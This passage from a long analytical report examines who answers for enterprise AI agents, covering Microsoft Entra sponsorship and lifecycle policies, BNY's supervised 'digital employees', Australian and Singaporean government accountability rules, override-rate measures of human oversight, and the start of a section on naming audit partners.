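If that accountant had been a co-sponsor since March, Whitby's departure would have mattered much less, because the agent would still have had a sponsor on October 1 who understood it. Co-sponsors are easy to add, since Entra allows many more of them than anyone needs, but somebody has to choose the second person and replace them when they leave. As in a group, each sponsor may rely on the other to watch the agent, and two people from the same team can easily leave together, for instance when the company closes a department.

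Having co-sponsors may not stop managers from accumulating agents either. According to Microsoft's description, the transfer task adds the manager as a sponsor of every agent the leaver sponsored, with no exception for agents that still have a capable co-sponsor. The administrator could use only the email task instead, but then someone would have to remove Whitby's name by hand.

A group sponsor also stays in place when a member resigns, but no particular person answers for the agent. The group's membership also needs to be kept up to date. If the company reorganizes the finance department and the group's last member leaves, the sponsor field still looks complete, but a message to the group reaches nobody.

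### Expiry unless renewed

Microsoft says that if a sponsor ignores the notice that an agent's access package is about to expire, the agent loses access to the resources in the package. *Control 2.26* divides agents into zones and recommends a maximum package duration for two of them. It also requires a person to approve each renewal with a documented business reason.

This does eventually catch an orphaned agent. Suppose Whitby's agent gets ledger access through a package that ends on December 31. The notices go to her disabled account, nobody renews the package, and the agent can't open the ledger on the first night of the year-end close. The accountants must then reconcile thousands of transactions by hand while an administrator works out why the agent failed and who may approve its access. If this takes four people three days, the company loses 12 working days during the close.

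The safeguard worked as intended in this case, and the company has finally found the agent, but it could have done so with less disruption. It might set packages to end in a quiet month such as May, and notify both the agent's sponsor and the accountants who rely on the agent.

Renewals also take time when nothing is wrong. A sponsor with 30 agents and quarterly expiry dates faces 120 requests a year, and approvers have to review each one too. People who get that many requests will probably start to approve them without reading them. Expiry also affects only the access that came in a package. Permissions the agent inherits from its blueprint remain, so it could lose access to the ledger and still read email.

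### Shutdown after inactivity

Bradley (2026) points out in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* that Entra's policy for inactive agents is free for every company, but administrators can't change its actions or intervals. The policy is in preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend using preview features in production. Bradley still recommends turning it on, after checking for seasonal agents and missing owners.

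Seasonal agents are the main risk. Suppose an agent prepares figures for the annual audit and last runs on January 31, 2027. Entra disables it 90 days later, on May 1, and nobody notices until the auditors come back the next January. The company can still recover it then, because Entra wouldn't delete it until the end of April 2028. But a sponsor can't turn an agent back on, so the audit team has to find a technical owner or an administrator. Administrators can prevent this by excluding seasonal agents from the policy, if they know which ones are seasonal.

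The policy would not affect Whitby's agent, which runs every night and so is never inactive, even if nobody has read its reports since September. Inactivity rules are good at clearing away abandoned drafts, which are numerous and mostly harmless. They can't detect the more dangerous case of an orphaned agent that is still posting entries to the ledger.

The notices have a similar gap. Administrators can add a fallback address for agents that have no owner or sponsor. But if Whitby had built a second agent that did become inactive, its sponsor field would still list her, so Entra might well send the warning to her old account instead of the fallback address.

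### Asking sponsors to reconfirm

Periodic reconfirmation comes closest to solving the problem, because it tests whether someone is there to answer. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Entra's lifecycle policies can combine it with notices, a grace period and enforcement. A company that asked every quarter would learn by the end of the year that nobody was answering for Whitby's agent, however active the agent was. These policies require a paid license, unlike the inactivity policy, and they are quite new. In May 2026, Lou Adesida of Microsoft said in reply to a question on Perina's event page (2026) that companies could require such reviews but that the process was still manual.

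In a March discussion, a Microsoft (2026) employee described rules in Agent 365, the company's product for managing agents, that continuously check for conditions like inactivity or a missing owner. When a rule finds one, it notifies someone, flags the agent, or disables or deletes it. Before relying on such a rule, a company should find out whether a former employee counts as "missing". If the rule checks only for an empty owner field, it won't find Whitby's agent.

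Enforcement is the difficult part of any such policy. Microsoft rightly notes in its planning guidance that "a lifecycle policy without enforcement is a document", but enforcement could also shut off an agent that a whole department needs because its sponsor is on a two-week vacation. A grace period and a second recipient for the notices reduce that risk.

When the time runs out, disabling the agent is a much better first step than deleting it. Microsoft explains that disabling leaves everything in place, so an administrator can wait a month for complaints and restore the agent if it turns out to matter. Deleting a blueprint is especially risky. If Whitby's successor deletes one that looks abandoned, Entra also deletes every agent identity made from it, and nobody can undo this after 30 days.

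### How common orphaned agents are

The number of agents is easier to establish than the number of orphaned ones. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, and acknowledged that this raises the question of who owns each one. Simform cites an earlier figure of nearly 40 million across tens of thousands of companies, an average of roughly 400 to 2,000 per company, though a few very large companies may account for most of them. Neither figure measures how many agents have a sponsor who still works at the company.

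Surveys of security staff are weak evidence on this point. Sellers of identity products pay for many of them, and respondents report what they believe about their systems, which may be wrong. Orphaned agents are especially hard to measure this way because respondents can't report agents that everyone has forgotten.

A company can get a better answer from its own directory. Entra's admin center shows the sponsors of each agent identity, which an administrator can compare with the list of disabled accounts. Simform suggests two further checks for predicting how many agents the next resignations will orphan: whether each employee with a Copilot Studio license has a manager on record, and whether any leaver workflow contains the transfer task. It would also be sensible to count how many agents each manager sponsors, since someone with 180 of them may not know what they do.

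## BNY: AI agents that report to human managers

BNY, the brand name of the Bank of New York Mellon, gives about 140 of its AI systems a human manager and an entry in the staff directory. The manager is supposed to assign the system's work and review the results. This is much more demanding and takes more time per agent than sponsorship in Entra, where a person can become an agent's sponsor by default and never look at the agent again.

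### What BNY calls a digital employee

BNY calls these systems "digital employees". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* describes one as a bundle of agents that runs with full or partial autonomy and has its own login and email address, so it can work in the bank's systems much as a person would. According to Microsoft, one of BNY's suppliers, each also has an avatar, an employee number and a supervisor.

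BNY's staff used to repair thousands of payments a day by hand, for example when a country code was missing. The bank's first digital employee for payments reads the address on a cross-border payment, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, and submits the corrected payment to a human reviewer. Another digital employee drafts replies to clients who ask why a transfer hasn't settled, and a human manager reviews each draft before it goes out.

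BNY's AI agents already had logins and direct managers in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital workers at US bank to get their own email accounts*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal interview from that year. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* counted more than 130 agents in 2026, up from 70 less than a year earlier. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* reported over 100 in the fall of 2025. Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026) dates "over 100" to early 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Forrester's count and is probably a few months too early.

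InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported that BNY had 134 digital employees in February and roughly 48,100 human staff, or about 360 people for every digital employee. Microsoft's figure of nearly 140 digital employees dates from May, and by August the human staff had fallen to 46,000.

BNY's other AI tools have multiplied much faster. American Banker's *BNY moves quickly to adopt AI solutions, platforms* reported 117 AI "solutions" in production at the end of September 2025, and PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reported more than 400 in November 2026. The bank uses "solution" loosely, and the total may include the digital employees, but most of the growth seems to have been in tools that have no employee number and perhaps no supervisor.

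### What the manager does

Managers watch a live dashboard that shows how many transactions a digital employee has processed, how long they took, how many it missed and how often human reviewers approved the results. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, says managers also give digital employees performance reviews, according to Business Chief's *BNY CEO*. No published account describes these reviews in detail, but they presumably draw on the dashboard figures.

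The figures still need interpretation. Microsoft recounts that reviewers kept sending back some of the payments system's responses that had nothing wrong with them, because the reviewers were used to doing the work another way. If the system had been scored on rejections, its score would have been lower because of those habits. Somebody who knew the work had to look at the individual cases, which is another reason to choose an owner from the business side.

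Before a digital employee starts work, it must pass sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and risk evaluations. OpenAI (2025), another supplier, names some of the bodies that review AI projects at BNY, including a board that considers data use and another that decides on release. BNY is also developing a "Digital Employee Agency", a formal process for deciding whether a job needs a person or a digital employee. The process is meant to cover onboarding, scorecards and eventually retiring outdated agents.

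The boards approve the agent and the supervisor is responsible for it afterwards, which leaves some room for dispute. If the payments system sent money to the wrong York because of a flaw that went unnoticed through all sixteen steps, its supervisor could reasonably blame the boards. The published accounts don't explain how BNY would divide the responsibility, what would happen to a supervisor who had approved the payment carelessly, or who takes over when a supervisor leaves.

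### How much of this comes from BNY itself

Nearly all public information about the arrangement comes from the bank or from companies that do business with it. Microsoft and OpenAI sell to BNY, and Vince joined OpenAI's board in the summer of 2026. Press reports mostly relay interviews with executives, and PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) draws on Microsoft's case study. Forrester comes closest to an outside view, because its analysts worked with the bank for months, though they invited BNY to speak at their conference.

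These sources agree well enough to establish that BNY assigns supervisors to its agents, but they are much weaker evidence that supervision makes the agents safer. Microsoft reports that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, and that a check that used to take five or six minutes now takes less than 30 seconds. But BNY introduced the automation and the supervisor together, and the automation alone could explain both results. A comparison with similar agents that had no named supervisor would be more informative, but BNY is unlikely to run one because it moves $2.5 trillion a day.

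### The agents that BNY's other employees build

BNY also encourages its staff to use Eliza, its internal AI platform, to build agents for their own work. Fortune (2024) described employees creating assistants for particular tasks and loading them with the bank's own data. OpenAI reported that 20,000 employees were actively building agents by December 2025. Forrester puts the share at more than one employee in three, PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* puts it above half, and BNY's *Technology & Innovation* page gives only "thousands". These figures count builders, not agents, but if each of the 20,000 had built just one agent, these agents would outnumber the digital employees by more than 140 to one.

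It isn't clear that any of these agents has a named owner. OpenAI describes mandatory training, tags, approval flows and access controls on Eliza, but doesn't mention any duty for the builder to review an agent later, renew it or hand it over before leaving. Eliza probably records who built each agent, which would help an investigator find the builder but wouldn't make the builder responsible for anything in particular.

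BNY limits the risk mainly by restricting who can use these agents. At first every agent was private to its builder. Certain teams and roles can now share theirs with up to ten colleagues. This restriction is a sensible substitute for formal ownership as long as the agent stays small. An analyst who uses a private agent to summarize reports reads the summaries herself and will stop using the agent if they are bad. Once ten colleagues rely on it, some of them won't know how it works, and she may not hear about its mistakes. It therefore seems right to require a named owner once an agent is shared.

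Other banks have different rules. According to PYMNTS, Goldman Sachs first encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, then restricted AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds each of them responsible for the code they commit. This rule is simple because committing code is a single act by one person. An agent keeps acting after its builder has finished, so a similar rule for agents would also have to specify who is responsible for what the agent does later.

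### Agents per company in Microsoft's registry

BNY's supervisors look after an unusually small number of agents. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that "tens of thousands of companies" had registered nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000 companies, the average is 400 to 2,000 agents per company. Levi Strauss, which is bringing more than 1,000 agents onto one Microsoft platform, falls within that range.

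If the number of companies had stayed the same, the later total of 50 million agents would average 500 to 2,500 per company, but more companies have probably joined. Duprey (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* that the total grew by more than 30% in a quarter.

A registered agent may not be in use. Microsoft lets a company connect platforms such as Salesforce and Databricks to Agent 365, which then adds their agents to the registry automatically. One connection could add hundreds of agents that nobody has used for months, so part of the growth may come from companies finding agents they already had. Duprey also says customers have audited 7.6 billion agent activities with Purview, Microsoft's compliance tool. That is about 150 per registered agent, and an agent that processes invoices could reach that number in a night or two. Many registered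 agents may therefore be doing very little, though not every customer audits its agents with Purview.

### An attention budget

Suppose an owner spends 15 minutes a month on each agent and works 160 hours a month.

| Agents owned | Review time per month | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 hours | 0.8% |
| 50 | 12.5 hours | 8% |
| 500 | 125 hours | 78% |

A manager can easily fit five agents around another job. Owning 50 takes more than a day and a half each month, which she might accept if her employer reduced her other work. Nobody can own 500 on these terms and do much else. A manager who can spare four hours a month can own 16, and someone who inherits agents from departing staff could easily pass that number without noticing.

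Reviewing 2,000 agents would take the company 500 hours a month, the work of only about three full-time employees. But three full-time reviewers wouldn't know what most of the agents were for. If 200 managers each owned ten agents that they understood, each manager would spend two and a half hours a month reviewing them. At the scale Microsoft reports, the main problem is therefore assigning agents to people who know the work. That would change if there were 144 agents for every employee, the ratio reported for non-human identities in general. Reviewing them would then take each employee 36 hours a month, almost a quarter of their working time.

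A manager also can't check much in fifteen minutes. Joan Pettifer, who owns the invoice agent, might spend five minutes on its permissions and any complaints, and ten minutes checking five of the month's 3,000 invoices. If the agent had matched 1% of them wrongly, her sample would have only about a 5% chance of including one of the 30 bad matches. For a 95% chance, she would have to check almost 300 invoices, which would take nearly ten hours. Her monthly review would reveal an agent that had gone badly wrong or that nobody needed, but not one that made occasional expensive mistakes.

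BNY's human reviewers check individual results, which takes a lot of time. If a payments agent corrected 1,000 payments a day and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, reviewing that one agent would take almost three hours a day. This may be worthwhile when a mistake could freeze a billion-dollar transfer, but a large company could not do it for every agent.

### Owning a class of agents

An owner can cover more agents in the same review time if she is responsible for a class of agents, for example through a blueprint in Entra. If 500 agents are copies of five templates, she can review the templates in an hour and a quarter a month, at 15 minutes each. She should also look at some of the copies, because they may serve different users or work with different data. Reviewing two copies of each template at the same rate raises the total to three hours and 45 minutes a month, which is still manageable.

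Giving a class of agents one owner saves review work only if the agents are alike. If 500 BNY employees each built an agent for their own purposes, an owner who reviewed ten of them would learn almost nothing about the other 490, even if all 500 were filed under "finance assistants". When agents do share a template, an error in its instructions causes every copy to make the same mistake on the same night. The owner then has fewer things to check, but missing an error does more harm.

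### Letting software do the routine checks

Software can monitor every agent all the time and refer only unusual cases to the owner. Agent 365 has a feature, still in preview, that shows a continuously updated view of each agent's risk. BNY logs every action its digital employees take, along with the stated reason.

How much time this saves depends mostly on the number of alerts. If the software flags 5% of 500 agents in a month, the owner has 25 to review, which takes six and a quarter hours at 15 minutes each. But an alert usually takes longer than a routine review. At an hour each, 25 alerts take 25 hours. If the software flags 20% of the agents, the owner needs 100 hours and saves very little time. She could raise the threshold to get fewer alerts, but she might then miss real problems.

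Software is well suited to counting failed transactions and detecting when an agent starts reading a new database, but it can't easily make an owner's business judgments, such as whether the company should still be doing the task. The logged reason for an action doesn't settle such questions either, because an AI model wrote it and it may not be what produced the action.

The two approaches work better together. Software could handle the routine checks, while the owner reviews the templates, looks into alerts and decides once or twice a year whether each class of agents is still worth having. One person might then reasonably own several hundred similar agents, but probably no more than a few dozen different ones. These numbers are estimates from arithmetic. A company would do better to limit each owner's review hours than the number of agents, because an agent that releases payments needs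 much more attention than one that books meeting rooms.

### Should companies treat agents as staff?

BNY's approach is attractive mainly because people already understand it. An employee who gets a strange email from a digital employee can look up its supervisor in the directory, as she would for a colleague. Managers are used to setting a narrow job, checking the results and deciding whether to extend the role. Staff records may also help when a manager leaves, because someone normally has to decide who takes over the team. If digital employees are listed with that team, they are harder to forget than if they were in a separate inventory. BNY hasn't described how it handles these handovers.

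The comparison with human employees fails when something goes wrong. A manager can ask a clerk why she released a forged invoice, compare her answer with what she said last week, and warn her that she could lose her job if she makes another mistake. An agent will also produce an explanation, but it may have little to do with the cause. The agent has no salary or reputation to lose, so a bad performance review has no effect unless someone changes its instructions, retrains it or restricts its access. An agent also can't share the blame as the clerk would, so its manager may bear all of it.

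Calling an agent an employee may make people check its work less carefully. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) reports on an experiment in which 1,200 managers reviewed identical documents that supposedly came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human. Managers whose companies already listed agents on their organization charts caught 16% fewer errors when the work was attributed to an AI employee rather than an AI tool. Managers who reviewed the AI employee's work were also 44% more likely to pass it on for further review instead of checking it themselves. Emma Wiles, who ran the study with researchers from Boston Consulting Group, suggests that people blame a named employee for mistakes they would otherwise consider their own.

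The result may not apply to BNY. Its payments reviewers seem, if anything, to have rejected too much, and they check the same kind of payment every day, unlike managers who review documents for a study. Still, the result is a good reason to separate the useful parts of the arrangement from the agent's name and avatar. The separate login, narrow job, dashboard and named supervisor would work just as well for an agent called "payment-address-checker" with no avatar.

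## Government rules in Australia and Singapore

Australian government agencies have less freedom than a company like BNY to decide who answers for their AI agents. By December 15, 2026, each agency must name an accountable owner for every use of AI that meets certain criteria, and record that person's name and email address in a register. Singapore's government has published voluntary advice on the same problem. The advice concerns the identity of each agent, whereas an Australian owner is accountable for a use of AI, which may involve dozens of agents.

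### The accountable official and the use case owner

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the Australian government on digital projects and writes its rules on AI. The current version of the DTA's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on December 15, 2025. It binds departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Government corporations can choose to follow it, and the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

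One of the two roles in the DTA's *Standard for accountability* is the accountable official, who answers for how a whole agency carries out the policy, reports the agency's high-risk uses to the DTA and acts as the agency's contact point. An agency can give this role to one person or a committee chair, or split it among several people. For example, APRA, which regulates banks and insurers, has a panel of three executives.

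An accountable use case owner must register a particular use of AI, assess its possible effects on people, monitor it once it is running, and recheck the assessment when something important changes. The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires an agency to finish the assessment before deploying the system. A use with a high inherent risk also needs a board or senior executive to govern it, and a review at least once a year.

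An Australian owner's duties are more definite than those of a sponsor in Microsoft Entra, who can hold the role without doing anything. The owner has to produce a document, and the register has a field for the date it was last updated.

The standard recommends that agencies consider sharing the role between business and technology staff, and it allows owners to delegate their "actions" to other suitable people. The word "actions" suggests that owners remain accountable for work they delegate, although the standard doesn't state this explicitly. Some agencies already name two people. The environment department gives each use case an executive sponsor and a business owner, according to a copy of its public statement kept by ANU Cybernetics, a group at the Australian National University. The DTA has an executive sponsor for each use case and a system owner for each computer system, according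 to its *AI transparency statement*.

### One register entry and sixty agents

The register must have at least 13 fields. The following entry is for an invented department that uses AI to help process grant applications.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use case name | Grant application processing |
| Reference number | AI-042 |
| Description | Checks applications against the rules and drafts a recommendation for a human assessor |
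| AI technology type | Generative AI |
| Lifecycle stage | Operate |
| Use of the government's AI technical standard | Partially applied |
| Domain | Service delivery |
| Usage pattern | Decision-making and administrative action |
| Accountable use case owner | Helen Marsh, with her email address |
| Why the policy applies | Influences administrative decisions; uses personal data |
| Inherent risk | Medium |
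| Residual risk | Low |
| Impact assessment last updated | November 3, 2026 |

High-risk uses need two more fields, for the dates of the last review and the next one.

Suppose the department runs 20 grant programs. In each program, one agent checks that an application is complete, another compares it with the eligibility rules, and a third drafts the recommendation. The register can still have just this one entry for all 60 agents, because the DTA's *Appendix A* defines a use case as a specific application of an AI "system or systems". An entry could cover far more agents, since the DTA lets an agency treat a general tool such as Microsoft Copilot as a single use case if the agency takes the precautions appropriate to the riskiest use. If 2,000 employees each built an agent in Copilot, one person could be the accountable owner of all 2,000 agents.

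Grouping agents this way lets Marsh judge once, instead of 60 times, whether AI should help assess grants. But the entry would be little help to an engineer who sees "eligibility-agent-14" in a log and wants to know whom to call, because none of the required fields lists the agents, their permissions or the person who can switch them off. Agencies may add their own fields, and the most useful would be a link from each entry to an agent inventory.

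Many agents don't need a register entry. The policy applies if, for example, a failure could cause more than insignificant harm, or the system uses personal data, materially influences administrative decisions or might deal with the public without human review. Joan Pettifer's invoice agent would probably be covered if a government department ran it, because it could pay the wrong company. An agent that books meeting rooms probably wouldn't be. Early experiments are exempt if they don't commit the agency to anything and pose no risk of harm. The Department of Finance has standing approvals for low-risk uses, such as drafting emails with Copilot. In its statement, which ANU Cybernetics also copied, the department asks staff to register only uses that those approvals don't cover.

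In June 2026 the DTA published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard. The first criterion in the DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* is that agencies must assign responsibilities for agents and human accountability for the resulting decisions. However, the accountability standard only suggests that officials "strongly encourage" use of the technical standard, and an agency can complete the register field by entering "not applied".

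### The deadline and the evidence so far

The DTA's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies until December 15, 2026, 12 months after the policy's effective date, to create the register and name an owner for each use case it covers. In a January announcement, the DTA (2026) also scheduled the last of the new requirements for December.

Agencies have longer to deal with existing uses of AI that they have not yet assessed. They have until April 30, 2027 to work out whether the policy applies and take the required steps. An old system could therefore go without an owner for another four and a half months, and unassessed systems are more likely than most to have nobody looking after them.

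Agencies must share the register with the DTA every six months, starting from when they create it. They must also record changes of owner, but the rules set no specific deadline. If Marsh resigned the week after her department sent its register, and the department replaced her immediately, the DTA's copy could still show her as the owner for almost six months.

There is little public evidence of compliance because agencies don't have to publish their registers. They must publish statements about how they use AI, and *APS AI Tracker* (Swift, 2025) saves each version with an AI-written summary of the changes. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* records that the commission reported a register with designated owners in March 2026. The education department's register moved from planned to in place in April, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*.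 APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* shows that the office first mentioned a register in October, in a statement that still had "XXXXX" in place of the date of its last update.

Other agencies were further behind, such as the Department of Social Services, which listed its assessment of AI use cases as "in development" and due on December 1, in a version copied by ANU Cybernetics. These few cases suggest that agencies are setting up registers roughly on schedule. They don't show how many entries have an owner, or whether those owners know they have that role.

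*AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) examined 110 agencies' statements under the policy's first version, which already required agencies to publish a statement and appoint an accountable official. Eleven statements didn't mention an accountable official, and seven more mentioned one without giving a position or contact details. The DTA told the researchers which 92 bodies it considered bound by the policy, and they understood it to regard all 92 as compliant. One of these was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014. The researchers also identified 30 other bodies that might be covered but for which they could find no statement.

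A public statement can also become less informative over time. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* shows that the authority's statement identified its accountable official as the Chief Information and Digital Officer until June 2026. The new version refers only to an "AI Accountable Official".

### Singapore's advice on agents' identities

Singapore published the first version of its framework for agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as guidance and stresses that humans are ultimately accountable. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the current version, 1.5, as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on May 20 after feedback from more than 60 companies.

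IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. The organization should tie this identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department", and record whether the agent is acting independently or on behalf of a particular person. It should also issue and track all identities from one central system, so that it can notice anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs.

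Letting one agent answer for another can make sense when an agent creates others for a single task. If a research agent starts 40 helpers at 9 a.m. and they have all finished by 9:05, naming a person for each would add nothing. An investigator mainly needs to know which agent started them and who is responsible for that agent. Entra doesn't allow one agent to answer for another, because software can't be a sponsor there.

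IMDA's recommendation on identities doesn't specify where a chain of supervision must end. If agent A supervises B, and B supervises C, then B and C meet the recommendation. A also meets it if A belongs to a department such as "Operations". IMDA insists elsewhere that organizations and the humans who oversee agents remain accountable, but an investigator who followed this chain would reach a department with perhaps 300 employees. A company can avoid this by requiring every chain to lead to a named person.

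IMDA separately suggests how to divide responsibilities among leaders, who decide what agents may be used for; product teams, who build, test and monitor them; security teams, who set baseline protections and look for weaknesses; and users, who complete their training and report faults. It also tells companies to settle in their contracts what outside suppliers must do, and to reconsider a project if the gaps are too large.

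### PwC's report-drafting agents

One of IMDA's case studies shows such a division in practice. PwC Singapore built a system that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. A user specifies the sections, and three agents, working mostly one after another, gather material from approved sources and write a draft from PwC's standard templates. Four parties answer for different parts of the work:

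- The use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it.
- The Technology Risk Management Team helps to assess the risks and advises on controls, including access rights and the choice of data sources.
- The AI Factory, PwC's development team, designs and maintains the system, builds in its safeguards and watches for changes in the underlying AI models.
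- The users and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

Suppose a draft cites a tax rule that the government repealed two months ago, and the error reaches the finished report. The reviewer should have caught it. If the error came from an old document in a connected database, the AI Factory may have to explain why the system could still retrieve it, and the risk team may have to explain its advice about that database. If nobody gave the reviewers time to check citations, the use case owner is also accountable. Dividing responsibility this way is more informative than naming one person, because each possible cause is assigned to someone who can address it.

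The division may also have a gap. According to the case study, PwC updates the templates as regulations and markets change, but none of the four descriptions includes this job. PwC may well have assigned it to someone without the short case study mentioning it. If no one has the job, the templates could go out of date even if all four parties do what their descriptions require.

The case study doesn't report any errors or how PwC dealt with them, so it can't show whether the arrangement works when something goes wrong. Report drafts are also a fairly easy case because a specialist reads each one before use, whereas nobody reviews the payments an agent sends overnight.

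### How the two sets of rules compare

| | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| What the record covers | A use of AI, with any number of agents | Each agent's identity |
| Who may be named | An owner with a name and email address | A supervising agent, a human user or a department |
| Splitting the role | Allowed, for example between business and technology staff | Encouraged, with duties for several teams |
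| Delegating tasks | Owners may delegate their actions to suitable staff | Left to each organization, which should record any authority that people delegate to agents |
| Who sees the record | The agency, and the DTA every six months | The organization itself |
| After a breach | No stated penalty | No penalty, because the framework is voluntary |

Australia and Singapore differ less on enforcement than the words "must" and "should" suggest. Weatherall and colleagues found that the first Australian policy set no consequences for agencies that ignored it, and that courts are traditionally reluctant to grant a remedy when someone breaches a mere policy. The current rules on owners and registers don't mention a penalty either. British rules for banks, by contrast, allow personal penalties for the responsible manager.

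Australia does have one advantage, because someone outside the agency receives the record. A DTA official can see that a use case has no owner, or that one person owns 70 of them, and ask about it. A Singaporean company can follow all of IMDA's advice without showing its records to anyone. The Australian public can't see the registers, but since March the DTA (2026) has kept a central register of agencies' transparency statements, which Weatherall and colleagues had recommended a month earlier.

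### One name or several

PwC's templates illustrate the best reason for having a single owner, which is that she answers for the result instead of a list of tasks. When a job is divided among four teams, somebody first has to describe the whole job, and no team is responsible for whatever the description leaves out. A single owner is responsible for it, so she has a reason to look for what is missing. She also can't settle a complaint by sending it to another team. If two teams each believe the other is checking the templates, she should find out, and if she doesn't, the failure is clearly hers. In an emergency, she can bring in the right team before anyone knows whether the model, the data or the instructions caused the problem.

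Critics of naming a single owner can reply that it misrepresents how these systems work. PwC's use case owner doesn't choose the model, configure the tools or read every draft. The companies that supply the model and the tools may change them without asking her. If such a change causes an error, the register lists someone who didn't cause it and couldn't have prevented it. This makes her a scapegoat, and it might lead the developers to test the next change less carefully because somebody else's name is on the system.

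The DTA's impact assessment form separates the officer who completes the assessment, the owner and the officer who approves it. *1. Basic information*, the guidance for that form, suggests recording who designs the system, who interprets its results, who monitors it and who can stop it in an emergency. It advises agencies to spread these roles where feasible, to avoid an "excessive concentration of responsibilities in a single individual".

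Both sides are right, because teams can neglect a task that nobody assigned, and a single owner can't control everything that several teams do. An organization can guard against both failures by making one person responsible for the whole and others for the parts, which is close to what PwC does. The owner is accountable for making sure every part has someone in charge, and each team for its own work.

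The Australian standard permits two owners to share the role without dividing its duties, an arrangement agencies should avoid. If Marsh shares her role with the department's head of technology and the supplier replaces the AI model, each may expect the other to recheck the impact assessment, she because the change is technical and he because it affects applicants. Entra's group sponsors have a similar weakness. Agencies that split the role should record who has which duty and who decides in cases of doubt.

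An entry that lists more names needs correcting more often, since each name can go out of date. If an entry lists five people and a fifth of the staff change jobs each year, the agency has to correct it about once a year on average. With 100 entries, that means roughly two corrections a week. An organization that can't keep up would do better to list one correct name than five names that include two people who have left.

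### Signs that oversight has become empty

However an organization divides the work, the people in charge may stop paying attention. To detect this among those who approve agents' actions, IMDA suggests measuring how often they reject or change what an agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to decide (the response time). A low override rate may mean that they approve everything, and a short response time may be a sign of fatigue or too much trust in the agent.

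A low override rate is ambiguous because a good agent gives people little to reject. Suppose a clerk reviews 200 invoices a month and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. A clerk who catches every error would reject two in an average month, but would have nothing to reject in about 13% of months. One month without a rejection is therefore weak evidence that the clerk isn't checking. A year without one would be very strong evidence, since about 24 bad invoices should have come up, but only if the company knows that the error rate is about 1%.

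The company can't get that figure from the override rate, so it needs another source. In another of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos lets an agent handle about 60% of its IT tickets without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. A similar audit of invoices the clerk had already approved would show how many errors she was missing. The company could also add 20 false invoices to her queue, with a safeguard to prevent payment. Catching 18 would show that she is checking, while catching only two would mean that she almost certainly isn't, whatever her usual override rate.

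A high rate isn't necessarily good either, as BNY's payment reviewers showed when they rejected correct results.

IMDA also suggests looking for people whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's. This may be more useful than the override rate on its own, because it depends less on how good the agent is. If five clerks receive invoices at random, they should see about the same share of errors. If four of them reject around 3% and the fifth rejects almost none, the agent doesn't explain the difference. The fifth clerk may be careless, or the others may be too strict, and someone would have to check the invoices to find out. The comparison fails if all five have stopped checking, because their rejection rates will then be similar.

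Response times are better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did. If it takes at least 20 seconds to open an invoice, an order and a delivery record, a clerk who approves in four seconds hasn't read them, but one who takes ten minutes may have studied them closely or just been away from the desk. IMDA also advises companies to make approval requests short and easy to digest. If this works, response times will fall even when clerks check properly, so a company should compare times only between similar requests in the same format.

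Both measures become less reliable once people know that a bonus or a reprimand depends on them. A clerk can wait 30 seconds before clicking "approve", or reject a few invoices a week to look alert. Using the figures to decide where to look more closely would be safer than setting targets for them.

The measures are also of little use for assessing named owners, who may never approve an individual action. Helen Marsh could own 60 agents and have no override rate. The nearest equivalent is how often her reviews lead to a change, such as a narrower permission or a retired agent. The Australian register doesn't record this, but it does show when someone last updated each assessment. If Marsh owned a dozen use cases and updated all their assessments the afternoon before the register went to the DTA, an official there would have good reason to ask her how carefully she had reviewed them.

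## Audit partners: what happened when the responsible person had to be named

The cases so far can't show whether being named makes a person more careful, because organizations like BNY introduced named owners, their duties and the technology at the same time. Auditing offers a closer test of the effect of naming alone.

Every year, outside accountants check a listed company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are reliable. One partner at the audit firm leads the work, decides how much the team has to check, and answers to the firm for the opinion. The partner's colleagues and the company's directors know who this is, but for a long time investors in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States usually saw only the firm's name. New rules then made the partner's name public without changing the partner's job, so if audits improved afterwards, publication could be the reason.

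The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audit firms in the United States, raised the idea in 2009 that partners should sign their audit reports. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) recounts the debate that followed. The PCAOB expected signing to make partners feel more accountable and to show investors who was responsible for each audit. The large audit firms objected that partners already had reputations to protect, and that nervous partners would order unnecessary checks at the client's expense.

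### Separating the rule from everything else

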